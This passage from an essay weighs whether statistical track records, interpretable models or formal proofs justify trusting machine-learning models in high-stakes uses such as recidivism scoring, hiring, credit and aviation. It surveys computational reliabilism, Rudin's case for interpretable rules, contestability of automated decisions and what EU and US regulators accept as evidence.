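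This is a good reply to anyone who insists on a causal explanation. It has less force against guarantees, because a proof that an alarm sounds for a certain range of readings doesn't depend on any theory of disease. (A monotonic constraint does depend on one, and the theory can be as wrong as the one behind radical mastectomy.)

The comparison with drugs also overlooks that a model's developers have every weight, so they can sometimes find out by analysis what no affordable trial would reveal. A drug trial in which none of 3,000 patients dies cannot rule out that the drug kills one patient in 10,000, and doctors accept this partly because they have no better way to find out. Even with lithium, doctors look beyond the average benefit and measure the drug's level in the patient's blood, because too much is poisonous.

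### Reliability without a view of the workings

Philosophers have turned the appeal to track records into a theory called computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed it for computer simulations, which go through too many steps for a person to check. They argue that a scientist has good reason to believe a result if it came from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a reliable espresso machine that made a good cup today will probably make a good cup tomorrow.

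Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability in this sense: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. Reliability therefore involves more than a high score on past cases. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma apply the theory to medical AI and argue that reliability can give doctors a reason to trust a model even if it is not transparent.

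In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and uses a notorious network to explain why accuracy isn't enough. Wu and Zhang trained the network in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals in over 1,850 identity photographs, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. Durán still considers it unreliable because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the researchers built no knowledge of either into the network.

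Reliabilists can accept a proof about a network as further evidence of its reliability, and Durán lists formal verification among the useful techniques. Reliabilists object only to requiring that people be able to see how a model works. Many guarantees, including those from conformal prediction and verifiers, don't require that.

Rare errors are a harder problem for the theory. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, himself a reliabilist, argued that a single egregious error can be enough reason to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if its success rate hardly changes. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the objection with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from the earlier Ariane 4 and had worked every time. On Ariane 5, the horizontal velocity was too large for the software to store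 as a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767.

Durán says that formal verification would have caught the error, but this is true only if the engineers had specified Ariane 5's range of velocities. The same module would have passed verification for Ariane 4's velocities.

Durán's reply to Humphreys starts with random errors. Durán argues that if an algorithm runs again under similar conditions and doesn't repeat the error, its users merely had bad luck and can go on trusting it. This argument doesn't apply to a model that always gives the same output for the same input, because it repeats its mistake every time that input recurs.

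Durán argues that when an error recurs, some of the evidence for reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and people should repair it. A system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because it had counted prescriptions for the patient's pets. Checking who the drugs were for would have prevented this, but people noticed the missing check only after the system had wrongly flagged someone. Learning from a failure comes too late if the first one is a catastrophe, and the argument from stakes is about such failures.

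Reliabilism also gives doctors limited help when they disagree with a model. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), it resolves the disagreement only if one of them is demonstrably more reliable, which is rare and hard to establish.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases. Rudin also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age.

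One of Rudin's examples predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use and whose formula is secret.

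The rules take only a few minutes to analyse. They are monotonic in prior offences, meaning that a longer record never changes a predicted arrest to no arrest. But for a woman with two prior offences, they predict no arrest at 20 and an arrest at 21, which is odd because they otherwise treat youth as a risk. Among 19-year-olds with no record, they predict an arrest for men but not for women. A defence lawyer could find both of these facts by reading the four lines of rules, but not from the accuracy figure.

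Rules like these are much harder to write for images, because a single pixel value means nothing on its own. Rudin has also worked on interpretable image networks, which show the parts of training images that a new image resembles. That comparison for one image does not limit what the network will do with the next. Some defenders of interpretable medical AI concede that it may be less accurate but argue that patients could still do better with it, because doctors may make better use of predictions they understand. That is possible, but it needs testing like any other claim about a treatment.

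Recent evidence supports Rudin where the inputs are meaningful. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports interpretable models for prisoners that improve predictive performance, narrow the gaps in error rates between groups, and ensure that progress in rehabilitation lowers the risk score. Monotonic credit models lost little accuracy on the largest datasets. If B is as accurate as A, d is 0 and B is the better choice no matter how rarely A fails. But on large image collections such as ImageNet, certified networks are more than 30 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary ones. A d of 0.3 would raise the break-even rate in the invented comparison from 2 to 30 in a million.

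### A rule that people can contest

A person may have a complaint about a model's decision even if the model does well on average. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness, distinguishes two kinds of arbitrary decision. An institution may apply its criteria inconsistently, or consistently apply one that makes no sense, like a coach who picks runners by the colour of their sneakers.

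People are often inconsistent. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that most of the judges it studied were not consistent with one another. A model that gives one output per input avoids this problem, even if its response can't be analysed. For example, ranking loan applicants by a cryptographic hash of their names would be perfectly consistent.

Consistency can even make an error worse. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that one arbitrary rejection by an employer or lender usually doesn't wrong the applicant, but that shutting someone out of a range of opportunities requires a justification. They report that over a third of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, used the same product to screen candidates. Suppose each of ten employers has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a certain applicant. The chance that all ten reject the applicant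 is one in 10 billion if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all use the same model. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to such models, which is the opposite of requiring a fixed response.

The right to challenge a decision is a better reason to want a known response. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives people this right for certain automated decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls a decision contestable if the person has enough information to demand that someone revoke or review it. The paper separates this from whether an institution should use the model at all, which depends largely on the model's track record. A good test score can justify using a model without giving a rejected applicant the information needed to challenge the decision.

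Institutions often offer a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant who would still have been denied an interview as a white woman or as a man of another race, but would have got one as a white man. Changing one characteristic at a time would not reveal this. With ten yes-or-no characteristics the employer must not use, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check for each applicant, and the employer might disclose only the harmless ones.

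A proof could cover all these combinations at once. If a verifier shows that no change in the ten characteristics can alter the decision for any applicant, nobody needs the 1,023 separate answers. If it finds a counterexample, people with similar inputs have evidence for a complaint. Huang and Grote's distinction between judging the model and judging one decision matters less here, because a property that holds for every input also holds for each person. The proof would still not rule out indirect discrimination, where a permitted input such as a postcode stands in for race.

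Some complaints also depend on facts that no analysis of the model can provide. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder who did badly on personality tests for low-skilled service jobs. The model's response could show that Behm would have got an interview with a better test result. Behm also had to show that his illness had lowered his result and that the illness did not affect his work.

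Huang and Grote propose letting people try a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. This works only if the model gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. If a score also varied with server load, applicants could not tell whether their change to the input had changed the score.

People might also object that an equally accurate model would have treated them better. *Model Multiplicity* found that similarly accurate models disagree about prisoners much less than they could in theory, and that giving each prisoner the lowest of the models' risk scores deals effectively with the remaining disagreement. The lowest score is also a fixed function of the inputs. If progress in rehabilitation lowers every model's score, it lowers the lowest score too.

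A fixed rule can still leave out what matters. The textbook chapter describes a program that decided how much home care people should get. One question was whether the person had any foot problems, and an assessor answered no for one person because that person was an amputee. Every proof about the program could have been valid, and the person would still have needed someone with the authority to look beyond the form.

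### What regulators accept as evidence

Of the authorities considered here, aviation regulators come closest to asking for proof. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sets out its objectives in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. As Christensen and colleagues summarise them, developers must provide generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data they have. They must also verify the model against its requirements and give evidence that it behaves stably across the whole operating domain, including unusual combinations of conditions. Christensen and colleagues add that statistical testing alone can't meet these objectives, because no finite test covers a large input space.

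EASA therefore asks for both testing and analysis, but not for a proof about every input. A generalisation bound, for instance, holds only with a stated probability. Christensen and colleagues write in one place that EASA requires correct outputs on every combination in their safety net's table, and in another that the safety net exceeds EASA's requirements. The objectives they list fit the second statement. They also report that developers have so far fitted machine learning into the usual certification process only for less critical functions, such as recognising runway signs.

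EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* by Avionics and Testing Innovations.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backup plans. Under Article 9, they must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set beforehand. Providers could offer a proof as evidence of robustness, but they can comply without one.

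These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The US Food and Drug Administration relies mainly on testing for medical devices. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that developers test an AI model on data independent of the training data, from patients who represent the intended users, and report the uncertainty of the results and the performance in relevant subgroups. The agency does not ask for a proof about the network. It also lets developers submit a plan for future changes, including how they will test each one. Once the agency has authorised the plan, developers can retrain the model within its limits without a new application.

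American bank regulators now demand less than they used to. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. Under the old guidance, regulators expected banks to check that a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. The agencies also withdrew other documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

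The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) says that the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, which include most credit scores. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism. The guidance therefore requires neither proof nor testing.

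American lenders do have a binding duty to the individual applicant. As Creel and Hellman point out, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to explain why they refused a loan. In their example, the lender's reason is an earlier bankruptcy, and an applicant who never went bankrupt can then have the record corrected. A proof about the scoring model would not have revealed the mistake, because the model responded correctly to a false input.
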